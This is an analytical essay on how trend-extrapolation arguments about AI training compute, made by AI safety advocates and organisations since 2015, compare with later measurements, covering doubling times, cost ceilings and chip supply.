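# Trend-extrapolation arguments in AI safety advocacy since 2015 and how they aged

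## What a trend-extrapolation argument is and who made them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Since about 2015, many of its advocates have argued from measured trends: how fast the computation behind the largest AI systems was growing, how quickly chips were getting cheaper, and how much computation a machine might need to match a person. They extended these trends into the future and concluded that safety work was urgent, or that their own organisations should follow a particular strategy. Engineers and demographers often extrapolate trends too, but the step from measurement to conclusion is unusually long in AI safety, because advocates use counts of arithmetic operations to support advice about what people ought to do.

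Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Some quantity, such as the computation that goes into the largest AI models, has grown at a steady rate.
2. It will go on growing at about that rate.
3. More of it yields more capable AI.
4. Much more capable AI is dangerous unless people prepare for it.
5. Preparation takes so long that it must start now, or must take a certain form.

The best-known example, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), presents data on past growth and reasons to expect more of it, then concludes in a short paragraph that it is "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today".

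### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model, which means adjusting its internal numbers as it processes examples. Some sources count in petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

These totals are usually estimates. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI multiplied the number of graphics chips (two) by their peak speed (1.58 × 10^12 operations a second each), the training time (five and a half days) and an assumed utilisation of 33 per cent. This gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the operations directly from the network's design gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The two figures are well within the factor of two or three that OpenAI was aiming for.

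Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, reports that training the Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, took around 700,000 operations, and that training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly a billion times as many as AlexNet's.

Forecasters therefore use logarithmic charts, on which each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by ten. A quantity that grows by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. In a 2001 essay, the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the number of internet hosts on both a linear and a logarithmic chart. The internet seems to appear suddenly in the mid-1990s on the linear chart, but the logarithmic chart shows it growing steadily for years before that. Logarithmic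 charts can also mislead, because a straight line is easy to extend and large errors look small. A threefold error moves a point by only about half a step.

The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. To convert it to yearly growth, count the doublings that fit into twelve months:

yearly growth = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

Three doubling times recur in the debate. The usual modern figure for Moore's law is 24 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5.2 months for the training compute of leading language models since 2020. OpenAI's 2018 figure for the largest training runs since 2012 is 3.4 months.

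| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12/24 = 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 5.2 months | 12/5.2 ≈ 2.31 | about 5-fold | about 3,000-fold |
| 3.4 months | 12/3.4 ≈ 3.53 | about 11.5-fold | about 205,000-fold |

A difference of less than two months between the faster rates becomes, after five years, a gap of almost seventyfold.

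### What advocates had inherited by 2015

The model for such forecasts is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, research director of Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) projected that the number would rise from about 60 to as many as 65,000 by 1975, which would take ten more doublings. Moore later recalled that he had "blindly extrapolated", according to the Los Angeles Times in *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015).

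Moore's projection came true, but he then slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years, as the Computer History Museum recounts in *1965*. Over the following decade, the old rate implies 1,024-fold growth and the new one 32-fold. So even in the founding example of trend extrapolation, ten years of accurate prediction did not justify expecting the same pace in the eleventh.

The law's meaning also changed over time. Bostrom, a philosopher, complained in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that it was unclear whether the doubling took one year or two, and whether the law concerned the density of components or the speed of chips. He proposed using the law's name for price-performance, meaning computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware. Price-performance differs from training compute, which also rises when a developer spends more or trains for longer.

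Other writers had used the falling price of computation to estimate when computers would match the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, which performs about ten million edge and motion detections a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second. He extended the price trend and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

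Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections instead, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second is two hundred times Moravec's figure, yet Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. When computing power doubles every year, a factor of 200 delays the date by less than eight years. Kurzweil himself noted that errors of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) move the date rather little. The assumed doubling time matters more. Bostrom, using a higher brain estimate of 10^17 operations a second, got 2015 with a twelve-month doubling time and 2024 with an eighteen-month one. He also warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

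None of these calculations was a case for safety work. Bostrom (2014) brought that case to a wide public in *Superintelligence*, with little use of charts. He retold a 1965 idea of the mathematician I. J. Good, that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom thought this prospect deserved the utmost seriousness even at a moderately small probability. He wrote that the case "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises", and remarked that the expected arrival of human-level machines had been receding by one year per year since the 1940s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early advocate of AI safety, more bluntly dismissed Moore's law in *Sustained Strong Recursion* as a "red herring" that could not be used to forecast when AI would arrive.

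Advocates in 2015 thus had forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, but the forecasters were mostly not arguing for safety work. The advocates' account of the danger came from people who distrusted those forecasts.

### The organisations

Several organisations combined trend extrapolation with AI safety advocacy. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It was still a nonprofit in 2018. An O'Reilly conference programme from that period lists a talk by OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, that paired the growth of training compute with planning for safe AGI.

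AI Impacts is a small research project that collects evidence on when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. Much of its work consists of analyzing other people's forecasts. Its *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, for instance, reconstructs step by step how Kurzweil's 2005 book arrived at 2045 as the date of the "singularity", his name for a rupture in history caused by runaway technological change. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded OpenAI's doubling time the day after OpenAI published it and noted that AI Impacts had not verified the calculations.

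Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, became a major funder of AI safety and published estimates of the computation that human-level AI might need. Former OpenAI staff founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and in July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that the most important thing to understand about AI was "how fast it is moving", as Henshall reported. The research group Epoch AI measures the trends. Most current figures for training compute come from its database, and people on every side of the debate cite them.

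In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the idea of runaway machine intelligence and names AI Impacts and Anthropic among the institutions where it has influenced discussion of existential risk.

### Where the argument can break

Each premise can be false while the other four are true.

A forecaster estimating past growth can measure the wrong thing. Moravec wrote that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers actually had stayed at around one million instructions a second throughout, because budgets shrank as chips improved. OpenAI later found that the total compute used to train landmark AI results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Both findings may be right, since one concerns the speed of a typical laboratory machine and the other the total work behind selected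 results. Still, the premise about past growth is usually the best supported of the five, because anyone who doubts the count can redo it. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI sorted the data four ways (all notable models, the largest models, the top language models, and the top models within leading companies) and found growth of four- to fivefold a year in each.

A trend can end even if it was measured accurately. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) accepted OpenAI's measurements but pointed out that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. A newer concern is the length of training runs. Epoch AI calculates that leading developers have lengthened their runs about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than roughly nine months make poor economic sense. At that rate, they will reach this limit around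 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so total growth could slow unless developers compensate with more chips.

Growing computation might also add little capability. Software Engineering Daily's *OpenAI* noted in introducing an interview with Amodei that a 300,000-fold increase does not mean models are 300,000 times better; the newer training methods could be more wasteful. Kurzweil called brain-scale hardware "necessary but not sufficient". Some large advances also barely stand out on a chart of computation. OpenAI estimated that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than the 0.117 used by an earlier image-recognition network.

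Measurements of chips are not direct evidence of whether capable machines are dangerous. Kurzweil is the clearest example of someone who accepted that the growth would lead to superhuman machines but was not alarmed. He thought they would probably look to ordinary humans like "transcendent servants". A milder objection concerns pace. According to a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, exponential growth need not produce an explosion of any kind, since a savings account at one per cent interest also grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich.

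The claim about preparation compares how long the danger will take to arrive with how long it takes to get ready, so the doubling time matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system would need a thousand times the training compute of today's largest. That is ten doublings, which take 20 years at the pace of Moore's law, 4.3 years at 5.2 months each and 2.8 years at 3.4 months each. If preparation takes ten years, there is a decade to spare at the slow rate and too little time at either of the fast ones. Advocates seldom had a measurement of the preparation time, and without one the growth rate cannot show that work must begin today. It is harder still to show that preparation must take a particular form. Someone who argues from a growth curve to founding a new AI company, for example, must also explain why research elsewhere, or regulation, would not be enough.

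If each of five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. That may be enough for an advocate who wants modest precautions, on Bostrom's reasoning that a serious danger merits attention even when its probability is well below 50 per cent. It is a weaker basis for an expensive or risky strategy that is worthwhile only if all five premises are true.

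### Two tests

Two tests apply to every claim in the following chapters. The accuracy test compares a projection, as originally stated and with any hedges, with the outcome for the same quantity over the same period. In 2018, for example, OpenAI called it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", which is weaker than a forecast that the trend would last. A later slowdown counts much less against that statement than against a reader's extrapolation of the trend to 2026.

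The load-bearing test is to remove the number from an argument and check whether the conclusion still follows. The term comes from Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, which describes a method that began in US military planning. Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if a plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if events could well overturn it. In his example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio, the assumption that the guest is free that evening is load-bearing, and on a first date it is also vulnerable. Planners should worry most about assumptions that are both, and Dewar warns that an organisation can forget it made them once everyone inside accepts them.

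Without the estimate of 10^14 instructions a second, Moravec's argument gives no date in the 2020s. The same test removes almost nothing from *Superintelligence*. Many arguments fall in between, because a rougher number would work as well as the exact one. In the illustration with ten years of preparation, the work would still be late if Epoch AI's doubling time of 5.2 months replaced OpenAI's 3.4. Only a rate close to that of Moore's law would change the advice.

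## The doubling time of training compute

OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time is based on fifteen AI systems. *AI and compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, presented the figure in May 2018, and a colleague of theirs cited it to Congress the next month. Other researchers have since measured the trend again with more data, and OpenAI's trend line can now be compared with the training runs that followed.

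### What OpenAI measured

Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. They measured the total compute used to train a single model because they thought it would track the power of the best models more closely than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre would.

For most papers, OpenAI counted the operations directly, and for the rest it worked from the hardware and the training time. For AlexNet, the first system in the series, the direct count is:

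1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion add-multiplies per image × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

The factor of 2 reflects that each add-multiply is two operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass, in which the network processes an image, and the backward pass, which takes more computation and works out how to adjust the network.

The two methods also roughly agree for systems other than AlexNet. For VGG, another image-recognition network, they gave 0.098 and 0.12 petaflop/s-days. The estimate for Google's translation system is less certain. The production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the research version, but in one pass instead of ten, which implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied its estimate for the research version by 32, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

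Errors of this size hardly matter in a 300,000-fold rise. The choice of systems matters more, and two of the fifteen fit the stated rules badly. DQN, a 2013 program that played Atari games, used about 0.00003 petaflop/s-days, roughly 1/200 of what AlexNet had used a year earlier. The entry for "neural architecture search", an automated method for finding good network designs, adds up the compute used to train 12,800 separate networks. An unusually low point near the start of a chart or an unusually high one near the end makes the fitted line steeper.

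The 300,000-fold figure can be calculated from just the first and last record-setters, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, roughly 320,000 times AlexNet's total. That is a little over 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months, which is close to the rate of the fitted line.

OpenAI later corrected its numbers. The original text, copied at AI Impacts, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, although the chart's caption gave 3.43. It also gave 18 months as the doubling time for Moore's law, which would have produced a 12-fold increase. The corrected page gives 3.4 months for training compute and two years for Moore's law, which would have produced a 7-fold increase. Neither change affects the contrast with the 300,000-fold increase in training compute.

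Most of the growth came from using more chips. Between 2012 and 2014, researchers typically trained on one to eight graphics chips. Between 2014 and 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, each perhaps five times as fast as the earlier chips. After that, new methods let researchers spread one training run over many more chips, and Google's specialised processors added speed. Some of this growth was a one-time catch-up from two chips to thousands. AlexNet ran on two consumer graphics cards, far less hardware than a large company could have bought in 2012. OpenAI rounded the trend to a factor of ten a year, a figure that Anthropic later repeated.

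The two-year doubling time for 1959 to 2012 comes from a 2019 addendum by Girish Sastry and others at OpenAI, who added ten older papers to the analysis and divided the history of training compute into two eras, before and after 2012. They considered the older estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten, but that is enough to distinguish the two rates over half a century. They also found that "AI winters", the periods when funding and interest collapsed, had little effect on the compute researchers used.

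### From the chart to the advice

OpenAI hedged the extrapolation in the same paragraph as its call for safety work. "Past trends are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue", Amodei and Hernandez wrote, nor what would happen while it did. In the next sentence, they argued that "even the reasonable potential for rapid increases in capabilities" made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use "today". This argument for precaution requires a fair chance of fast growth, and it would still hold if the growth stopped. Amodei and Hernandez were somewhat more confident about the trend itself, which they thought could last "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough. In the addendum, OpenAI said it was "very uncertain" about the future. Without relying on a forecast, it also recommended more public funding for academic AI research because some of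 that research was becoming expensive.

In June 2018, Greg Brockman went further, using the trend in his written *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* to two subcommittees of the House of Representatives to argue that AGI could arrive sooner than people commonly expected. He argued that AI systems depend on algorithms, data and compute, and that more compute also meant more data, because newer systems could learn from unlabelled text or generate their own data in simulation. Compute, he wrote, was doubling every 3.5 months. "We expect this trend to continue", he added, pointing to more than 45 start-ups designing AI hardware. He expected "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years".

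Brockman then said that OpenAI did not know whether this "incoming tsunami of compute" would be enough for AGI, and that it seemed "unwise to be too confident in either direction". His mild advice to Congress was to pay for better measurement of AI progress and to lay the foundations for international coordination before a military arms race could begin. He used the 3.5-month figure again that September in his O'Reilly talk, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*.

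Readers outside the company also drew conclusions from the analysis. *On AI and Compute*, a post written for the effective altruism community, says the analysis "blew me away". Its author at first took it as evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought.

### Garfinkel's reversal

Brockman had used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the opposite interpretation of the data was at least as natural. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for AI Impacts that he revised in February 2019, he argued that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had also overestimated how much each increase contributed to AI progress.

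Suppose someone in 2018 was impressed by the previous six years of progress in AI and believed that training compute had grown 12-fold, or about 3.6 doublings, as an 18-month Moore's law would imply. Compute had actually doubled about 18 times, so each doubling had produced only roughly a fifth as much progress as this person supposed.

Garfinkel also argued that faster growth is harder to sustain, citing Ryan Carey's argument that financial and physical limits would end the trend within a decade. If compute was the main driver of progress and its growth was about to slow, then progress should slow too, while capabilities were still disappointing. He regarded this as close to the default interpretation, because people in other fields treat rising inputs as bad news. Drug companies speak of "Eroom's law" (Moore's law backwards) because their research spending has grown exponentially while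 the flow of new drugs has stayed flat.

In a footnote he considered a reply, which has three steps:

1. Estimate, from evidence unrelated to recent AI progress, the least compute that could do what the human brain does.
2. Predict that developers will reach this amount before growth hits its limits.
3. Argue that having that much compute would be nearly enough to train systems that can do a large part of what people do.

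If all three steps hold, faster growth is a reason to expect AGI earlier, perhaps in five years instead of ten. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three convincing at once. Even if someone did, he thought OpenAI's data would mainly lead people who already accepted the argument to expect AGI sooner, and would give others little reason to find near-term AGI more likely.

His reversal also has a weakness, because it assumes that people already knew how quickly AI was improving and had misjudged only the input. Many observers judged AI by a few famous results and had no clear rate of progress in mind. Learning that a major input was growing tenfold a year could reasonably change their view of both the input and the rate of progress.

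### Had the trend already ended?

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Training it took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. About 31 months earlier, AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860, so the record had not quite doubled in the time that a 3.4-month doubling time implies nine doublings.

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that growth had stalled just after OpenAI described it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that Lyzhov put GPT-3's training compute at only 1.5 times AlphaGo Zero's and the doubling time since 2018 at more than two years. But Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote in their paper *AI and Compute* that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3".

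The two analyses disagreed because they used different baselines. Lyzhov measured from AlphaGo Zero, the previous record, while Lohn and Musser compared GPT-3 with a trend line fitted to the whole period since 2012. That line had reached about 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 was below it by a factor of five and a half, or about eight months behind the trend, which is hard to notice on a chart that covers a 600,000-fold rise. In October 2017, the same line was at only about 36 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero was some fifty times above it, and the line took about 19 months to catch up.

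Lyzhov was nonetheless right that the 3.4-month rate had failed. If the trend had held, GPT-3 should have used far more compute than AlphaGo Zero, and soon the gap was clear whichever starting point was used for the trend line. Lohn and Musser's line passed a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021. The largest models that Sevilla and colleagues had recorded by early 2022 used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 9,000 petaflop/s-days, which is less than a hundredth of the projected amount. Lohn and Musser themselves suspected that a slowdown had begun.

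### Larger samples

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI had used in 2018. They confirmed that growth sped up around 2010 to 2012, when the doubling time of training compute fell from about 21 months to about six. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, compared with more than elevenfold at OpenAI's rate.

OpenAI's estimate was accurate for the years it covered. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their larger dataset to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an uncertainty range of 2.8 to 6.2. But five years was too short a period to extrapolate from, and it ended with an exceptional burst of spending by DeepMind.

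They preferred to explain the burst as a separate trend, which large companies had begun in late 2015 with models 10 to 100 times bigger than the rest. On this account, OpenAI's line was too steep because it ran through both groups. Training compute for ordinary models kept doubling every six months, while compute for the largest doubled about every ten. But the ten-month figure came from only 16 models, which the researchers had separated out partly by intuition. They admitted that they were not confident in the distinction and that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

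The ten-month doubling time proved too slow. Extended from early 2022, it gives a largest training run of about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2025. GPT-4 had already used more than that in 2023, and the actual record in July 2025 was about 35 times the projected figure. Anyone who replaced OpenAI's trend with this one would have greatly underestimated compute growth instead of overestimating it.

Current estimates are slightly faster than the six-month rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported fivefold annual growth, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold, or doubling times of about 6 to 4.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models.

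### Extending the line to 2025 and 2026

The growth in training compute from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, shows how wrong a literal reader of OpenAI's chart would have been.

- The two dates are 93 months apart. At 3.4 months each, that is about 27.4 doublings, or growth of about 170 million-fold.
- From 1,860 petaflop/s-days, the line reaches about 3.2 × 10^11.
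- Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. The line overshoots it by a factor of roughly 50,000.
- The actual growth was about 3,100-fold, or 11.6 doublings. The realised doubling time is therefore 93 / 11.6, or about 8 months.

Starting the trend line at AlphaGo Zero makes the extrapolation look worse, for the reason given above. Lohn and Musser's lower line, extended to the same month, overshoots Grok 4's training compute by about a thousandfold. That is still a very large miss, but it is fifty times smaller purely because of where the line begins.

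Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took nearly 10^27 calculations to train, about twice as many as Grok 4. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. If GPT-6 Astra took 10^27 calculations, the trend line from AlphaGo Zero would have reached that level in May 2021, more than five years early, and would be nearly 500,000 times too high by September 2026.

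| From | To | Growth | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (September 2012) | AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 320,000-fold | 61 | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 (May 2020) | 2-fold | 31 | 32 months |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1,600-fold | 62 | 5.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | Grok 4 | 3,100-fold | 93 | 8.0 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 6,200-fold | 107 | 8.5 months |
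| AlexNet | Grok 4 | 1 billion-fold | 154 | 5.2 months |

From AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute doubled every 5.2 months on average, the same rate that Epoch AI measures for language models since 2020. The match is partly luck, since the two calculations cover different models, but it suggests that AlphaGo Zero was the anomaly and that the long-run pace has been fairly steady. The rate also depends on which models are compared. Parekh notes that training compute for OpenAI's GPT models grew fifty-million-fold between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-6 Astra, a doubling time of just under four months, which seems to support OpenAI's original rate. But GPT-1 was a small model, and AlphaGo Zero had used about 9,000 times as much compute the year before.

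A pause in 2025 again led people to declare the trend over. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, expected no new run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributed the dip to market pressure to release a model quickly, and predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would probably exceed GPT-4.5. The next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did exceed it, and PC Gamer reported that Brockman described it as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics chips.

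The record for training compute only about doubled in the 14 months from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, while fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by more than six. This could be the start of a real slowdown, and so a third end to the trend, but the two years after AlphaGo Zero looked similar.

### How much the arguments needed the number

OpenAI's case for starting safety work still holds after the correction. In the earlier illustration, a dangerous system needed a thousand times today's compute and preparation took ten years. At the realised doubling time of eight months, compute would grow a thousandfold in 6.7 years, so preparation that started today would still finish too late. The argument depended on compute growing much faster than Moore's law, which it did. Training compute grew 3,100-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, compared with the 15-fold growth that a two-year doubling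 time would have produced.

Brockman's testimony contains two forecasts. The stronger one, that "this trend" would continue, was wrong. At one doubling every 3.5 months, training compute should have grown about 145,000-fold in the five years to June 2023. The record at the end of that period, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, was only about 130 times AlphaGo Zero's. The weaker forecast, that compute would increase substantially each year, was more accurate, although the published record barely rose in the first two years.

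Brockman's suspicion that AGI might come early has held up better, though he had refused to commit himself on the question. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, described the model as probably marking the arrival of AGI, and that Brockman closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". The launch came eight years after his testimony, and the model took a tiny fraction of the compute that the 3.4-month doubling time implied for that date. His recommendations on measurement and coordination would have made sense at half the growth rate.

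Garfinkel was right that the 3.4-month pace could not last, but the slowdown in capabilities that he thought should follow did not occur. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months. His own reasoning helps explain why the failed extrapolation did so little damage to the advocates' case. If compute grew far less than the trend implied and AI still advanced this quickly, each doubling of compute after 2018 must have accompanied more progress than someone relying on the trend would have expected. Some of that progress came from better algorithms, which FLOP counts do not measure.

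## Limits on growth: money, chip prices, chip supply and power

If the compute used in training runs grows more than tenfold a year while chips get cheaper much more slowly, a single run soon costs more than any company could pay, and not long afterwards more than any country could. Critics of the 3.4-month doubling trend concluded from this that growth had to slow. Some also concluded that AI would have to progress by other means, such as better algorithms or smaller models built for particular jobs. That second conclusion follows only if the slower growth in compute would be too slow to drive much progress.

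Both conclusions mattered to safety advocates. Slower growth would leave more time to prepare, and a shift away from scaling would undermine forecasts that used training compute to predict what AI could do.

### Carey's budget for one experiment

Carey published his calculation in July 2018, two months after OpenAI described the trend. He needed to know what the largest experiment so far had cost, how fast the cost of the largest experiments was rising, and the most anyone would pay for one.

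Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, an upper estimate that included preliminary runs. The final training run would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental prices, but he guessed that computing cost Google about a tenth as much internally, which made the final run about $3 million. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on all their research and development in 2017. For the US government he set the limit at $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, which was about the Manhattan Project's peak share.

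The rest follows by arithmetic:

1. The compute used in the largest experiments grows tenfold every 0.97 years.
2. The price of computation falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
3. Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, or about 3.7 to 4.6 years.
4. Going from $10 million to $200 billion takes 4.3 tenfold increases, or about 4.9 to 6 years.
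5. If new specialised hardware made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend could run for three more tenfold increases, or 3.4 to 4.2 years.

The shortest and longest paths give Carey's range of 3.5 to 10 years, or early 2022 to mid-2028. He wrote that the trend could last much beyond a decade only if the economy grew at least tenfold a year. He called his figures upper bounds and allowed that the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected.

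Carey calculated that compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years, which is 1.03 tenfold increases a year. In a footnote, he mistakenly used 0.97 as the yearly figure when he subtracted the fall in prices. With this corrected, the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. The company and government deadlines then come three to six months earlier, which hardly affects the conclusion.

The trend ended well before Carey's earliest date, but not because developers ran out of money. When GPT-3 fell behind the trend in May 2020, its training run had probably cost about $4.6 million, not much more than Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero's final run. The company ceiling was still more than four thousand times higher. Developers could have paid for far larger models in 2019 and 2020, but perhaps few yet saw a reason to. Carey had shown the latest date the trend could end, and his caveat about disappointing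 returns comes closer to explaining why it ended so early.

### The trend line in dollars

Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022, using cloud rental prices for chips. One petaflop/s-day took about 57 hours on Google's TPU v3, a specialised AI processor, and cost about $450. They assumed that the chips always ran at their advertised maximum speed, although researchers rarely get more than 30 to 50 per cent of it. This made training look cheaper than it was, and the trend easier to sustain. On this assumption, training GPT-3 would have cost only $1.65 million, but they thought the $4.6 million figure was more accurate.

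They then priced the models that the 3.4-month trend line implied, and compared the results with famous public projects.

| Date on the trend line | Cost of the largest model | Comparable expense |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $9.4 million | |
| End of 2021 (about a million petaflop/s-days) | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
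| October 2024 | about $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | more than US GDP | |

Lohn and Musser thought a single model was unlikely to cost even as much as the search for the Higgs boson, so they expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it had not broken already.

The Apollo figure looks too high. Lohn and Musser put the programme at 2.2 per cent of GDP a year, but Carey had found that NASA's entire budget peaked at $4.5 billion in 1966, when US GDP was $815 billion, or about 0.55 per cent. The trend is so steep that correcting this fourfold error, which amounts to two doublings, would move the milestone only about seven months earlier.

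### Why cheaper chips bought so little time

The growth in cost depends on a subtraction:

doublings of cost per year = doublings of compute per year − doublings of compute per dollar per year

If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it doubles 3.53 times a year. If compute per dollar also doubles every two years, the cost still doubles 3.03 times a year, so it takes about a sixth longer to reach any given level. The projected crossing of US GDP, four and a half years after the end of 2021, would therefore come about nine months later.

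In Lohn and Musser's own projections, the training cost passes US GDP in June 2026 if chip prices stay flat, in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubles every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubles every two. Even doubling every year, which is faster than almost any measured rate, would only have delayed this until later in the decade.

Cheaper chips offset a larger share of the growth since 2020, which has been slower, at fivefold a year, or 2.32 doublings. According to Epoch AI, computing performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, or 0.58 doublings. That offsets about a quarter of the growth, compared with a seventh in the two-year case above. The remaining 1.74 doublings mean that the cost should rise about 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.5-fold growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports.

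The limit that ended the old trend also applies to the new one, but it takes effect later. If a run costs $1 billion today and the cost grows 3.5-fold each year, a run in a little more than eight years would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year.

### Too few chips, too many to coordinate

Lohn and Musser made two further arguments that did not depend on anyone's willingness to pay, the first of which concerned the number of chips in the world. Starting from shipments of 123 million graphics chips in one quarter of 2021, they estimated Nvidia's share (15 per cent), the part that went to data centres (37 per cent), and Nvidia's share of the data-centre market (80 per cent). This gave about 35 million AI chips a year. They warned that the true number was probably much lower, because data-centre chips cost more than ordinary ones, which made Nvidia's revenue a poor guide to the number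 of units.

Lohn and Musser calculated that by December 2025, a single model on the trend line would need every chip in every cloud data centre for three years. They added that a tenfold error in their estimate of chip supply would move this date by only a year.

The supply limit was somewhat tighter than Lohn and Musser had calculated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the company's leading chip of 2023. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If all those chips had worked on one model at 30 per cent of their maximum speed, they would have taken about eight years to reach the trend line's level for that date.

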